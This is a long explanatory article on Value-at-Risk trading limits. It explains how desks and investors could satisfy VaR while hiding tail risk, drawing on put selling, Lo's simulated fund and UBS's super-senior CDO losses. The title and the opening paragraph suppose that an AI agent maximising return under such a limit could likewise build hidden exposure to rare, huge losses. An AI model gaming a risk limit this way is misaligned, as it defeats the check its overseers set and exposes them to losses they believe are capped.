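# Value-at-Risk limits and hidden tail risk: trading desks before 2008 and AI agents

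## What Value-at-Risk measures and how it became a trading limit

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a firm's estimate of the loss that its portfolio has only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. Large American banks developed the measure in the 1980s, and by the time of the 2008 financial crisis it was the most widely used gauge of trading risk. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more. A trading desk can therefore stay inside a VaR limit while building up exposure to rare, enormous losses, intentionally or not. An AI agent told to maximise return under such a limit could do the same.

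### The cut-off and the losses beyond it

The simplest way to compute VaR needs only a record of past prices. Bookstaber (2009), in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, took a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives through the steps; he had overseen firm-wide risk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. List every position in today's portfolio. Collect the daily returns on each for the past 250 trading days, about a year, and work out what the whole portfolio would have gained or lost on each day. Then sort the days and pick the one at the chosen rank, which for a 10% cut-off is the 25th worst. (His last step smooths the result by fitting a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.)

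In a record of 500 daily results, the five worst days make up 1%, so the fifth-worst loss is roughly the one-day 99% VaR. The sixth-worst loss, or a point between the two, would be an equally reasonable estimate. Statisticians call such a cut-off a quantile. If L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest number x for which the probability that L exceeds x is no more than 1%.

Now compare two invented portfolios whose records differ on a single day.

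| | Five worst days in 500 (loss, $ million) | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 6.0, 5.5, 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Portfolio B | 81.0, 5.5, 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |

Expected shortfall (ES), in the last column, is the average loss across a specified worst share of outcomes, here the worst 1%. It is four times as large for B as for A. VaR is the same for both, and would be even if B's worst day had cost $8 billion. But ES separates the two portfolios only because the record already includes the $81 million day. Before that day, ES would have shown almost none of this risk either.

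For years, many risk managers misleadingly called VaR the "worst case loss", Rowe (2013) recalls in *Risk Management Beyond VaR*. He suggests calling it "the minimum twice-a-year loss" instead, because 1% of a trading year is two or three days and the phrase makes people ask how big the loss could be on those days.

### What the calculation takes from the past

*Risk Management* (RiskMetrics Group, 1999), a guide for practitioners, compares the three main ways firms compute VaR. Historical simulation, the method used in the 500-day example, applies actual past price moves to today's portfolio. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the estimate can reflect a crash only if the data include one, and at 99% the result depends on just a few days.

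With the parametric method, analysts use past data only to estimate how widely each price moves (its volatility) and how far prices move together (their correlation). They then assume that returns follow a normal distribution and multiply the portfolio's standard deviation by 1.65 for a 95% VaR or 2.33 for a 99% VaR. These fixed multipliers make it easy to convert a VaR from one confidence level to another. For example, J.P. Morgan's highest 95% VaR in 1998, $55 million, becomes about $78 million at 99%. The US Federal Reserve discouraged this conversion because real trading results often do not follow a normal distribution. The method also works poorly for options, whose prices do not move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset.

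In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws random market scenarios and revalues the portfolio in each. The analyst can choose a distribution with "fat tails", in which extreme moves are more common than in a normal distribution, but the volatilities and correlations still come from past returns.

Every version of VaR therefore assumes that the past is a fair sample of the future. Before the crisis, firms generally used about two years of data, according to *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), a magazine report on VaR's part in the crisis. For a bank in early 2007, that meant data from the top of the housing boom. A longer record does not fully solve the problem. Bookstaber gives the example of two assets that moved together for half the period and in opposite directions for the other half. Averaged over the whole period, they look uncorrelated, though they never were, and the model credits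 the bank with diversification it does not have.

No method can measure a position that nobody has entered into the calculation. Bookstaber told the subcommittee that large institutions commonly left out some positions because they were off the balance sheet, too complex to model or too new.

### From one bank's report to a limit on every desk

Before VaR, a trading firm controlled its risk with many separate limits. Rowe's examples include caps on a bond desk's sensitivity to interest rates at each maturity, on its holdings from any one issuer, and on an options desk's sensitivity to prices and to volatility. Risk committees kept getting requests for higher limits but had no real sense of how much risk the existing ones allowed. Notional limits, which cap the face value of positions, were no better as a measure of risk, since two derivatives with the same face value can carry very different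 risks.

Dennis Weatherstone, who chaired JPMorgan in the early 1990s, had run its foreign-exchange desk, but he could not tell whether the risk in the bank's shares offset the risk in its bonds or added to it. According to Nocera, a team under Till Guldimann spent about seven years on the problem and settled on one number, the loss that a portfolio had a 95% chance of not exceeding over the next 24 hours. Weatherstone then received a report at 4:15 every afternoon that showed each desk's estimated profit or loss beside its risk, with totals for the whole firm.

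Banks soon used VaR to limit how much risk each trader could take. Before that, when a trader reached a limit and wanted more room, Guldimann could only "ask around" about whether the trader was any good. Once the bank had converted all its limits to VaR, he could compare a trader's profits with the VaR taken to earn them, and a trader who made more money with less VaR had a good case for a higher limit.

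Suppose portfolio B above earns slightly more than portfolio A on ordinary days, as compensation for the risk of a rare terrible day. Until that day comes, B shows more profit for the same VaR, so a manager who follows the rule in good faith moves capital towards it.

JPMorgan made the method freely available in October 1994, when its risk group published a fifty-page technical document and free data on volatilities and correlations in roughly twenty markets, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001). The package, called RiskMetrics, became the benchmark in a field with little standardisation, and the team behind it became a separate company in 1998. Around the same time, the US Securities and Exchange Commission told firms to disclose their market risk in figures, and most of them chose VaR.

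A firm breaks its overall VaR limit into limits for business areas and the groups inside them. In one sample structure from RiskMetrics Group, a business area has a limit of $20 million, and its three groups have limits of $10 million, $12 million and $8 million. The group limits deliberately add up to more than the area's limit, at $30 million, because the groups will seldom all have bad days together. But the extra allowance is based on past correlations, which change abruptly in a crisis. The area's true risk can then rise towards $30 million before its estimated VaR does. Some banks also kept cruder limits. Chase Manhattan capped open positions and concentrations, among other things, for cases "where statistical assumptions break down".

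### The 1996 Basel amendment

Bank supervisors tied capital to VaR in 1996. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors suffer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, amended its 1988 accord to make banks hold capital against market risk by the end of 1997. The industry had asked to use its own models instead of a standard formula, and the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the conditions for doing so. A bank had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, using at least a year of data and a price shock equivalent to ten trading days. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past sixty business days.

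Banks could scale a one-day VaR up to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The result was then multiplied by three, so each $1 million of average one-day VaR tied up about $9.5 million of capital. A desk that earned the same profit with less VaR therefore saved its bank a good deal of money.

Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high. The Committee replied that models miss fat tails, sudden changes in volatility and correlation, intraday trading and exceptional events, and that they simplify the valuation of options. But the same multiplier applied to every bank whose model performed acceptably, so portfolios A and B would have needed the same capital. The Committee was stricter about the risk that a particular bond issuer would default. It kept a minimum charge for this risk, at half the standard amount, because banks had offered little evidence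 that their models captured it.

### How supervisors check the number

A bank that computes its own VaR has a reason to report a low one. Backtesting checks for this by comparing the number of days on which losses exceeded reported VaR with the number expected. An accurate 99% VaR model should produce two or three such breaches over 250 days. National rulebooks still include this test. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, from the central bank of Bahrain, sorts banks by their number of breaches into green, yellow and red zones, which determine the multiplier on their capital. Under the original Basel scale, up to four breaches left the multiplier at three, and ten or more raised it to four. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), explains that the yellow zone exists because either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce a count in that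 range.

Supervisors count breaches and ignore their size because VaR is a forecast only of how often losses will pass a line. Counting is also practical. If the model is right, each day has a 1% chance of a breach whatever the portfolio contains, so a supervisor can work out which totals would be suspicious. To test the size of losses, the supervisor would need a view on the shape of the tail, and a year of trading supplies only two or three observations of it. A more extreme cut-off would supply even fewer. RiskMetrics Group notes that losses should pass a 99.9% VaR about once in four years, which is too seldom to verify much.

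The backtest counts a loss one dollar over the VaR estimate the same as a loss that ruins the bank. A disaster that strikes on average once in ten years has about a 10% chance of falling within any given 250-day window. Most windows therefore show no sign of it, and a window that includes it shows one extra breach, which may well leave the bank in the green zone.

### Bonuses and limited liability

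Traders typically earn a salary and a yearly bonus that rises with the profit on their positions. In a bad year the bonus falls to zero, and the trader may lose the job, but nobody sends a bill for a share of the loss. This is limited liability: the position of someone who shares in gains and bears losses only up to a cap. (The phrase comes from company law, where shareholders can lose no more than they put in.)

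Suppose a position earns $10 million a year for nineteen years and loses $500 million in the twentieth. The bank loses $310 million overall, while a trader paid 5% of each year's profits collects $9.5 million. If the trader shared losses at the same rate, the trader would owe $25 million for the last year. Limited liability by itself makes any large gamble attractive to the trader. A VaR limit rules out gambles that swing widely from day to day, because those raise VaR, but allows those that earn steady profits and rarely fail.

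Guldimann came to think that this had happened. He told Nocera that banks had begun to pay managers for keeping risk low as well as for making profits, and that managers responded by taking on many "asymmetric risk positions", which bring small gains and very occasionally a huge loss. One example is selling credit default swaps, which insure against a company's default, and selling options far from the current price works similarly. Guldimann's view deserves weight because he ran the team that devised VaR, but he was speaking after the crash, and the article cites no bank, trader or amount to support the charge. The same positions would also appeal to a manager who honestly believed that the loss would never come.

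### What VaR does well

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and VaR's harshest critic, calls it "a fraud" because the 1% it leaves out can determine whether a firm survives. Most of the risk managers Nocera interviewed accepted that premise but still used VaR. Aaron Brown, once of Morgan Stanley, argued that a firm that does not manage the other 99% of days will go out of business anyway. He also found it useful to see losses repeatedly exceed VaR, because this meant that either the calculation was wrong or the market had stopped behaving normally. Bookstaber sharply criticizes VaR's performance in a crisis, but would still choose it if he had to describe a portfolio's near-term risk with a single number. He also doubts that VaR was the main cause of the 2008 crisis, since anyone could see without a model that banks' holdings of mortgage securities had grown from a few billion dollars to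 thirty or forty billion.

The case for using VaR to measure ordinary risk is strong. It gave executives a common unit for bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, and it changes with market conditions. David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described a mortgage trade whose VaR rose from $1 million to $6 million in a week, though the trade itself had not changed. He added that VaR works better the more liquid the asset and the longer its history. Subprime mortgages, as Rowe points out, were fairly new, and their default record came mostly from years of stable or rising house prices.

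## Selling options under a 99% limit

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. The buyer pays a premium for this right, which the seller keeps whatever happens. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a trader sells a three-month put with a strike of 93. If the index ends at 95, the buyer has no use for the option and the trader's profit is the premium. If it ends at 70, the trader owes the buyer 23. A put is "out of the money" when its strike is below the current price, and investors buy such puts as insurance against a crash. Acadian's *Crash Risk*, an asset manager's guide, explains that the buyer gains a floor under the investment and the seller takes on the risk below the strike.

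Like an insurer, the seller therefore collects small, regular payments and occasionally takes an enormous loss. If the chance of that loss is below 1% over the period the VaR covers, a 99% VaR leaves it out.

### A position with no measured risk

A hypothetical position earns $10,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $1.5 million on the other 0.5%. A real put seller's daily results vary more, but two outcomes keep the arithmetic simple. The chance of a loss on any given day is below 1%, so the 99% cut-off falls among the profitable days and the VaR is a gain of $10,000.

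A hundred identical positions, which all fail on the same day, earn $1 million on a good day and lose $150 million on a bad one. The chance of a bad day is still 0.5%, so the 99% VaR shows no loss. A desk could hold a thousand of these positions under a VaR limit of one dollar. But if the chance of failure were 1.1%, the VaR of the hundred positions would be $150 million.

One position gains an average of $2,450 a day (0.995 × $10,000 − 0.005 × $1,500,000), and a hundred positions gain $245,000. Even an honest trader who maximised average profit within the VaR limit would keep adding positions, since each one raises the average and uses none of the limit. Backtesting would not help much. The position fails on average about 1.25 days in a 250-day year, and the chance of at least five breaches, which would take a bank out of the green zone, is about 1%.

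Average profit is a poor target for a firm that can go bankrupt. Suppose the firm has $100 million of capital. With a hundred positions, it would lose more than that on the first bad day, which arrives after 200 trading days on average. If the firm instead maximised the average growth rate of its capital, it would hold only about 16 positions, a number that does not depend on the VaR limit, and would lose about a quarter of its capital on a bad day.

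Even the positive average depends on a probability that is very hard to measure. If the true daily chance of failure were 0.66% instead of 0.5%, the average gain would be zero. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates that estimating a 5% yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data. By the same formula, if the daily chance of failure stays constant, telling 0.5% from 0.66% with reasonable confidence takes about thirty years of daily results. An honest maximiser could therefore easily be scaling up a position that loses money on average.

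Options make such positions easy to build. In *Life after VaR*, Boyle, Hardy and Vorst describe a trader who starts with no money and reaches a target by selling very large numbers of puts with strikes far below the current price. Armstrong argues more generally in *How to make a million* that derivatives let a trader choose the whole distribution of outcomes, and so combine an acceptable VaR with an arbitrarily large gain on most days and a disaster on the rest. His results are mathematical, and he expects anyone who tried the strategy to meet practical difficulties. The results do not depend on options specifically, and the safest slices of mortgage pools later produced a similar pattern of returns.

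### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo then showed how good a put seller's record can look. He used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to simulate a hedge fund he named Capital Decimation Partners. The fund starts with $10 million and each month sells puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The puts expire within three months and have strikes about 7% below the index. The options exchange requires sellers to post collateral, which limits how many puts the fund can sell.

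| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value as a percentage of starting value | 2,721% | 367% |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the riskless interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Investors use it to compare funds that take different amounts of risk. The simulated fund's Sharpe ratio was twice the index's. It achieved this without any skill at picking investments, and Lo doubts that many investors would pay hedge-fund fees for it once they knew the method.

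The fund's first trade carries a risk that doesn't appear in its record. On December 20, 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sells 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 and collects about $1.06 million. Four weeks later the index has risen to 419, the puts have lost most of their value, and the fund is up 8.1%. Each put covers 100 units of the index, so if the index had fallen by 20% before the puts expired in March, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than its capital. The S&P 500 had fallen by about that much on a single day in October 1987, but it had no comparable fall between 1992 and 1999.

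Through July 1998, the fund had lost money in only two of 79 months, and never more than 2.8% in a month. Then Russia defaulted on its debt, and the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September. Nobody could have predicted losses of that size from its earlier results. The next two months were its best ever, and it finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor looking only at annual returns would not have seen the losses.

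An investor who demanded to see the fund's positions would find the sold puts. Lo therefore invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which sells no options. A trader can reproduce a put seller's results by buying a share as its price falls and selling it as the price rises, a technique known as delta hedging. In Lo's example the share costs $40, and the fund reproduces the sale of two-year puts on 10 million shares with a strike of $25. On the first day it needs only 7,057 shares, worth about $282,000. If the price dropped to $15 overnight, those shares would lose about $176,000. If the price slid to $15 over two years, the fund would keep buying on the way down and lose about $100 million. Lo supposes a portfolio of 500 such shares, in which most investors would mistake the pattern for ordinary bargain hunting.

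Lo calls selling such puts a well-known trick of unscrupulous fund managers. He also notes that catastrophe reinsurers, who insure insurance companies against disasters such as hurricanes, openly take on the same kind of risk. Reinsurers know the probabilities and sizes of their possible losses and set aside capital to match. A put seller who holds capital only against VaR has no such reserve, even if the seller is honest.

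### When VaR penalises diversification

The hundred positions in the earlier example all failed together. Suppose instead that they fail independently, each on 0.5% of days. A sensible investor would prefer this portfolio because it has the same average gain and almost no chance of a ruinous day.

| | 100 positions that fail together | 100 independent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily gain | $245,000 | $245,000 |
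| Chance of a losing day | 0.5% | 39% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million in a day | 0.5% | about 1 in 20 million |
| 99% VaR | none (a gain of $1 million) | $3.53 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $74.5 million | $3.8 million |

In the independent portfolio, the 99% cut-off falls on a day when three positions fail. Those three lose $4.5 million and the other 97 earn $970,000, so the VaR is $3.53 million. A desk with a VaR limit of $3 million could not hold this portfolio but could hold the dangerous one, which can lose $150 million in a day. Both VaR figures are correct, since the independent portfolio does lose money far more often, but a manager who compared profit with VaR would choose the dangerous portfolio. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the independent portfolio as less risky.

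*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) turned this complaint into a formal standard by defining a "coherent" measure of risk as one with four properties. A portfolio that does worse in every outcome should have a higher risk figure (monotonicity). Doubling every position should double the figure (positive homogeneity), and adding a sum of cash should reduce it by that sum (translation invariance). The risk of two portfolios together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. In the example, the VaR of each of the hundred positions is a gain, but the VaR of the independent positions together is a loss of $3.53 million.

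Whether VaR rewards diversification in a given case depends on the cut-off. An exercise in Financial Risk Forecasting's *Chapter 4 Risk measures* uses two independent assets, each with a 10% chance of losing 100. With a 15% cut-off, each asset alone has a VaR of zero, but the pair has a VaR of 100 because the chance that at least one loses is 19%. With a 5% cut-off, each asset alone has a VaR of 100 and the pair's VaR is also 100, so VaR rewards diversification. VaR can also penalize diversification in bank lending. *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* gives the example of a loan that is very unlikely to default. Alone it has a 99% VaR of zero, but a large pool of such loans has a positive VaR because some of them will almost surely default.

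The problem arises with assets that hardly move for long periods and then jump, such as pegged exchange rates, risky short-term bonds and some options. These assets also suit someone who wants a steady profit and a low VaR. The problem seldom arises with most shares and floating currencies, because their returns are spread out more smoothly.

Independence is also hard to verify. Lo describes two funds whose results are unrelated on ordinary days but which have a one-in-a-thousand chance of both suffering the same shock. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations, the long-run correlation between the funds is just under 1%, but the correlation when the shock comes is about 91%. A VaR model that used the long-run figure would treat the two funds as almost perfectly diversified.

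### An investor who owns the whole loss

The traders discussed so far maximise average profit, and someone who dislikes risk might behave better. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied a risk-averse investor, to whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last. He has no bonus, has no employer to deceive, and bears all his own losses.

He wants to do as well as possible at a single future date. Call his wealth on that date W and his starting wealth W₀, and let u be the function that converts wealth into satisfaction (utility). He chooses how much to have in each possible state of the economy, and he solves

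maximise E[u(W)], subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

The first condition is his budget. Here ξ is today's price of a dollar in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. It is high for the worst states, because money is scarce in a slump and a dollar is worth more. The second condition is the VaR limit, under which the probability that his wealth falls below the floor F can be at most α, say 1%.

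Without the limit, he would buy less wealth in the states where wealth costs more, and would end up below the floor in some bad states. To satisfy the limit, he must raise his wealth to the floor in enough of those states that the rest have a total probability of no more than 1%. Only a state's probability counts toward the 1%, however large the shortfall, so he chooses the states where reaching the floor costs least. These are the mildly bad ones, where the gap is small and each dollar is fairly cheap. The worst states have the widest gaps and the highest prices, so he leaves them uninsured. Whatever his wealth or taste for risk, the uninsured states are the worst ones, up to a total probability of exactly 1%.

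To pay for this insurance against smaller losses, he gives up some wealth in every other state, both the good ones and the worst ones, which he leaves uninsured. He would have lost heavily in the worst states anyway, and giving up wealth there makes those losses larger.

One of Basak and Shapiro's sets of parameters shows the scale of the effect. An investor starts the year with $100 million, a floor of $90 million and a 1% limit. Without the limit, their formulas imply a 28% chance that he ends the year below the floor, and in the worst 1% of states he has $45 million or less. With the limit, the chance of ending below the floor drops to 1%, but in that 1% he has $40 million or less. No outcome lies between $40 million and $90 million. Most people would probably consider this a fair trade, and the limit has worked as intended. A regulator who cares mainly about bank collapses would object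 that the worst losses are larger.

In the cases Basak and Shapiro tabulate, the VaR limit makes losses in the abandoned states only 1% to 10% larger than they would be with no limit. If the investor must instead cap the average amount by which he falls short of the floor, valued at today's prices, he keeps more wealth in the worst states than he would with no limit. In many of the tabulated cases, his losses in those states are two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this cap, though the two are nearly equal for more cautious investors over short periods.

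As the market starts to fall during the year, the investor sells shares, like anyone protecting a floor. If it falls further, to the point where he might or might not end up in the abandoned states, he buys shares again and holds more than he would with no limit. He is betting on a recovery that would bring him back to the floor. If the recovery does not come, he takes a larger loss, which the limit permits. Basak and Shapiro show that this plan is equivalent to holding a fully insured portfolio and selling options that lose the seller money only in the worst 1% of states. The way the limit is written thus leads a careful investor, with his own money at stake, to take a version of the put seller's position.

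Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to the same problem and found that the investor moves towards insuring all states, which eases the difficulty that Basak and Shapiro identified.

### A limit recomputed as the portfolio changes

In Basak and Shapiro's problem, the limit applies to wealth on one date, and the investor may trade freely until then. Banks, however, recompute VaR every day. Cuoco, He and Isaenko added this practice to the model. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) summarises their finding that VaR limits work better when the firm keeps re-evaluating the portfolio's VaR with the latest information.

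This should help if prices move continuously. Over a short enough period, a portfolio's gains and losses are then close to normally distributed, and its VaR is roughly proportional to its exposure to the market, so a cap on VaR is also a cap on exposure. The investor who wants to double up in a falling market cannot, because buying the shares would immediately raise his VaR. The same check would restrain Lo's second fund, whose holdings grow as the price falls.

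Basak and Shapiro had also considered repeated limits and reported that the optimal plan keeps the same structure. The disagreement seems to come from what the investor can do between checks. He can still plan a bet within each period if the limit applies to wealth at the end of the period, but he has much less room to do so if it applies at every moment to the positions he then holds.

Recomputing VaR works better only under certain assumptions. One is that the investor is a standard one, who dislikes risk and bears his own losses. Armstrong and Brigo drop that assumption and find that neither VaR nor expected shortfall restrains a trader with limited liability. The explanation in terms of exposure also assumes that prices move without jumps. The invented position at the start of this section has a fixed 0.5% chance of losing $1.5 million in a single step, so a bank could recompute its 99%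 VaR every hour and find no loss each time. A far out-of-the-money put is somewhere in between. Its measured risk rises as the index drifts down towards the strike, so a daily limit has time to work unless the index falls by 20% in a day.

### Taleb and Jorion

The dispute over whether traders would exploit VaR on purpose is older than these models. In a 1996 interview with the trade magazine Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb*, Taleb predicted that traders would "find the smallest crack in the VAR models" and take the largest position that showed the least risk. He thought they had every reason to, because they shared in the profits but not the losses. His example was a trader who bets on the difference between two bonds with slightly different maturities. Some systems treat the two as the same bond, so the VaR is tiny and the trader can build a position large enough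 to bankrupt the firm.

Taleb's best evidence came from the 1980s. The clearing firms that handled option traders' accounts used to count the options each trader had sold and telephone anyone who had sold too many. After the firms switched to a statistical measure of risk, traders built up enormous positions in sold puts. Taleb believed that these positions, together with computer-driven selling by large investors, helped speed up the crash of October 1987, and that the clearing firms afterwards moved back towards counting. The story closely matches the put seller's arithmetic, but it is one trader's recollection, without names or amounts, and it does not show what those traders intended. In the same interview, he said that many people with steady incomes from selling options "could be fooling themselves", because they had not traded long enough to suffer the loss.

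Philippe Jorion, who wrote a well-known textbook on VaR, defended the measure. According to Taleb's rejoinder, *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), he and Jorion agreed on many core points. But Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it. VaR's defenders argued that it would have prevented losses such as those of Orange County in California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after borrowing heavily to bet on interest rates. Taleb replied that nobody needed a probability model for that, since simple arithmetic shows that a fund that has borrowed until its investments are ten times its capital will fail if prices drop by 10%.

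Taleb also thought a bad number was worse than none. He said in the interview that a pilot with a faulty altimeter will crash, while one with no altimeter will look out of the window. A firm that trusts its VaR will take larger positions than it would without one. This argument does not require any trader to cheat, and Basak and Shapiro's investor gives it some support. Taleb expected harm to whole markets as well, because firms with similar limits would all have to sell at once. In Basak and Shapiro's model, VaR limits make share prices more volatile when markets are falling and less volatile when they are rising. But in the model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, the limits tend to stabilise the market overall.

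Taleb wanted risk managers to replace VaR with a list of crisis scenarios, without probabilities, and the loss in each, such as $150,000 if two securities reached certain prices. Jorion gave his best answer a few years later in *Take a chance on this* (2001), a review of a book by Taleb. He accepted that recent data cannot measure infrequent risks. But he pointed out that Taleb's alternative was no different from the stress tests risk managers already used, and could be no better than people's ability to imagine a disaster.

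Traders can also game a list of scenarios. If they know what is on it, they can look for positions that lose money only in some other scenario, just as they can look for losses with a probability below 1%. They had reason to look. In *How to spot a VaR cheat*, Humphreys wrote about energy traders whose companies had begun to adjust their pay for risk, and explained how easily those traders could appear to be taking no risk. Of Lo's two funds, a list of scenarios would have worked better for the first. A sudden 20% fall in the index is an obvious scenario to include, and on the day of the fund's first trade it would have exposed a possible loss of $10.5 million. For the second fund, a sudden fall in the share price to $15 would have shown a loss of only $176,000 on a position that could lose $100 million.

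## UBS and its super-senior mortgage securities

UBS, a Swiss bank known mainly for managing wealthy clients' money, wrote down its holdings of American mortgage and consumer debt by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Roughly half, $21.7 billion, came from securities with the highest credit rating, to which the bank's VaR model assigned almost no risk. The losses are unusually well documented because the Swiss regulator ordered UBS to investigate itself. The bank published a summary for shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), published that autumn, confirmed the bank's account of the causes.

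### How a pool of mortgages yields an AAA slice

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. Banks gathered thousands of these loans into pools and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. They divided each pool into several slices, called tranches. The bottom tranche paid the most interest and took the first losses, and each higher tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out the ones below it.

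A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applied the same method to a pool of bonds. In a "mezzanine" CDO, most of those bonds came from the lower slices of mortgage pools and had ratings well below AAA, the top grade. The CDO's top slice was still rated AAA. Bankers called it super-senior because it ranked above the CDO's other AAA slices.

Weak bonds can produce a strong slice. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds of equal size, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and its super-senior slice makes up the top 60%. The slice loses nothing until the pool has lost 40%. If the bonds fail independently, the chance that more than 40 fail is less than one in a trillion, and the slice deserves its rating.

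Now suppose the bonds all depend on national house prices, which have a 90% chance of holding up and a 10% chance of slumping. Each bond has a 5% chance of failing if prices hold up and a 55% chance if they slump. A bond's overall chance of failing is still 10% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%). But in a slump about 55 bonds fail, and the super-senior slice loses about a quarter of its value. Its chance of losing money has risen from almost zero to about 10%.

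Pooling mortgages averages out individual defaults, so the top slice loses money only in a slump severe enough to wipe out everything beneath it. Holding that slice is much like having sold a put option with a strike price far below the market. The lower slices can disappear quickly in a falling market, so an AAA rating on a super-senior slice means less than the same rating on a government bond. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, neither UBS nor the rating agencies allowed for this difference before August 2007.

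Investors thought super-senior slices were almost riskless, so the slices paid very little interest and few outside buyers wanted them. Towards the end of the housing boom, banks could keep creating CDOs only as long as a few banks, including UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, were willing to keep the top slices themselves. UBS's managers thought this willingness helped make the business successful, but they did not see that the whole market had come to depend on it.

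### From cheap funding to first-day profit

UBS's CDO desk in New York employed only 35 to 40 people at its peak, according to The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008). The desk bought mortgage bonds and stored them in a "warehouse" until it had enough for a CDO, then sold the lower slices to investors and kept the super-senior slices. It earned fees of roughly 1.25% to 1.5% on a mezzanine CDO, against 0.3% to 0.5% on a CDO made from better bonds, a difference of about $10 million on a $1 billion deal.

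The desk needed a great deal of money to hold these securities, and UBS supplied it cheaply. The bank was rated AA+ and could borrow at low rates. Until the summer of 2007 it passed the money on to all its businesses on the same terms, no matter what they bought or how hard it might be to sell. The desk could therefore run a carry trade, holding securities that yielded slightly more than they cost to fund. Because the margin was thin, only a very large position was worth having. If the desk cleared 0.1% a year after all costs (an invented figure), a $1 billion position would earn $1 million a year and a $50 billion position would earn $50 million.

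The desk then used two kinds of trade to hedge the small risk it thought remained. In a negative basis trade, it insured a whole slice, often with a monoline, a company that specialises in guaranteeing bonds. In an AMPS (Amplified Mortgage Portfolio) trade, it bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. According to the shareholder report, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, the desk took these percentages from statistical studies of past prices, which indicated that the protection would cover any loss, and it "considered the position as fully hedged". AMPS protection cost less than insuring the whole slice, so the trade showed a higher return.

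Finally, the desk booked its profit immediately. If a slice was expected to earn $1 million a year for five years, the desk could record up to $5 million on the first day, and that year's bonuses would reflect it. Later changes in the slice's value did not directly affect bonuses the traders had already been paid.

Of the $50 billion in super-senior slices that UBS held, it had bought $20.8 billion from other firms. The desk wanted these positions, at least at the rate the bank charged it for funding. Until he read the shareholder report, Salmon had suspected that UBS simply got stuck with slices it could not sell.

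### A $1 billion slice with a 2% hedge

Suppose UBS holds a super-senior slice with a face value of $1 billion and has bought protection against the first 2% of losses.

| Fall in the slice's value | Loss before the hedge ($ million) | Hedge pays ($ million) | UBS loses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 30% | 300 | 20 | 280 |

The price history the desk studied contained only losses like those in the first two rows, which the hedge covers in full. In the invented CDO above, a 58% loss in the pool would cause the 30% loss. UBS would then lose $280 million, or 280 years of profit at $1 million a year. A 4% hedge would reduce the loss only to $260 million.

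By the end of 2007, AMPS trades accounted for about 63% of UBS's super-senior losses, and the losses had used up much of the protection. Investors who sued over the write-downs alleged that the bank's risk models assumed AAA bonds would always keep at least 98% of their face value. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recorded the allegation in *City of Pontiac v. UBS AG* (2014), but it was never tested at trial. If it is true, anyone who trusted the models would have thought a 2% hedge covered every possible loss.

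Insuring the whole slice would have protected UBS better, but not completely. A monoline insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when CDOs are losing value, which is when its customers need to be paid. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. UBS relied mainly on its own internal ratings of the insurers and did not take this risk into account.

### How $50 billion left the risk reports

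UBS's risk controllers used a position's credit rating to choose the price history for its VaR calculation. According to a passage from the shareholder report, reprinted alongside The Economist's article, they used a five-year series for the AAA-rated super-senior slices in which prices had hardly moved, so even an unhedged slice added little to VaR. Staff came to regard the slices as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key internal risk reports.

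The risk controllers could have examined the loans underlying the CDOs but generally did not, and apparently neither did the CDO desk. The trading systems did not distinguish CDOs from ordinary asset-backed bonds, or record the borrowers' credit scores, the year they took out their loans, or whether another lender had first claim on the house. Anyone who doubted the AAA rating would therefore have had little to check it against.

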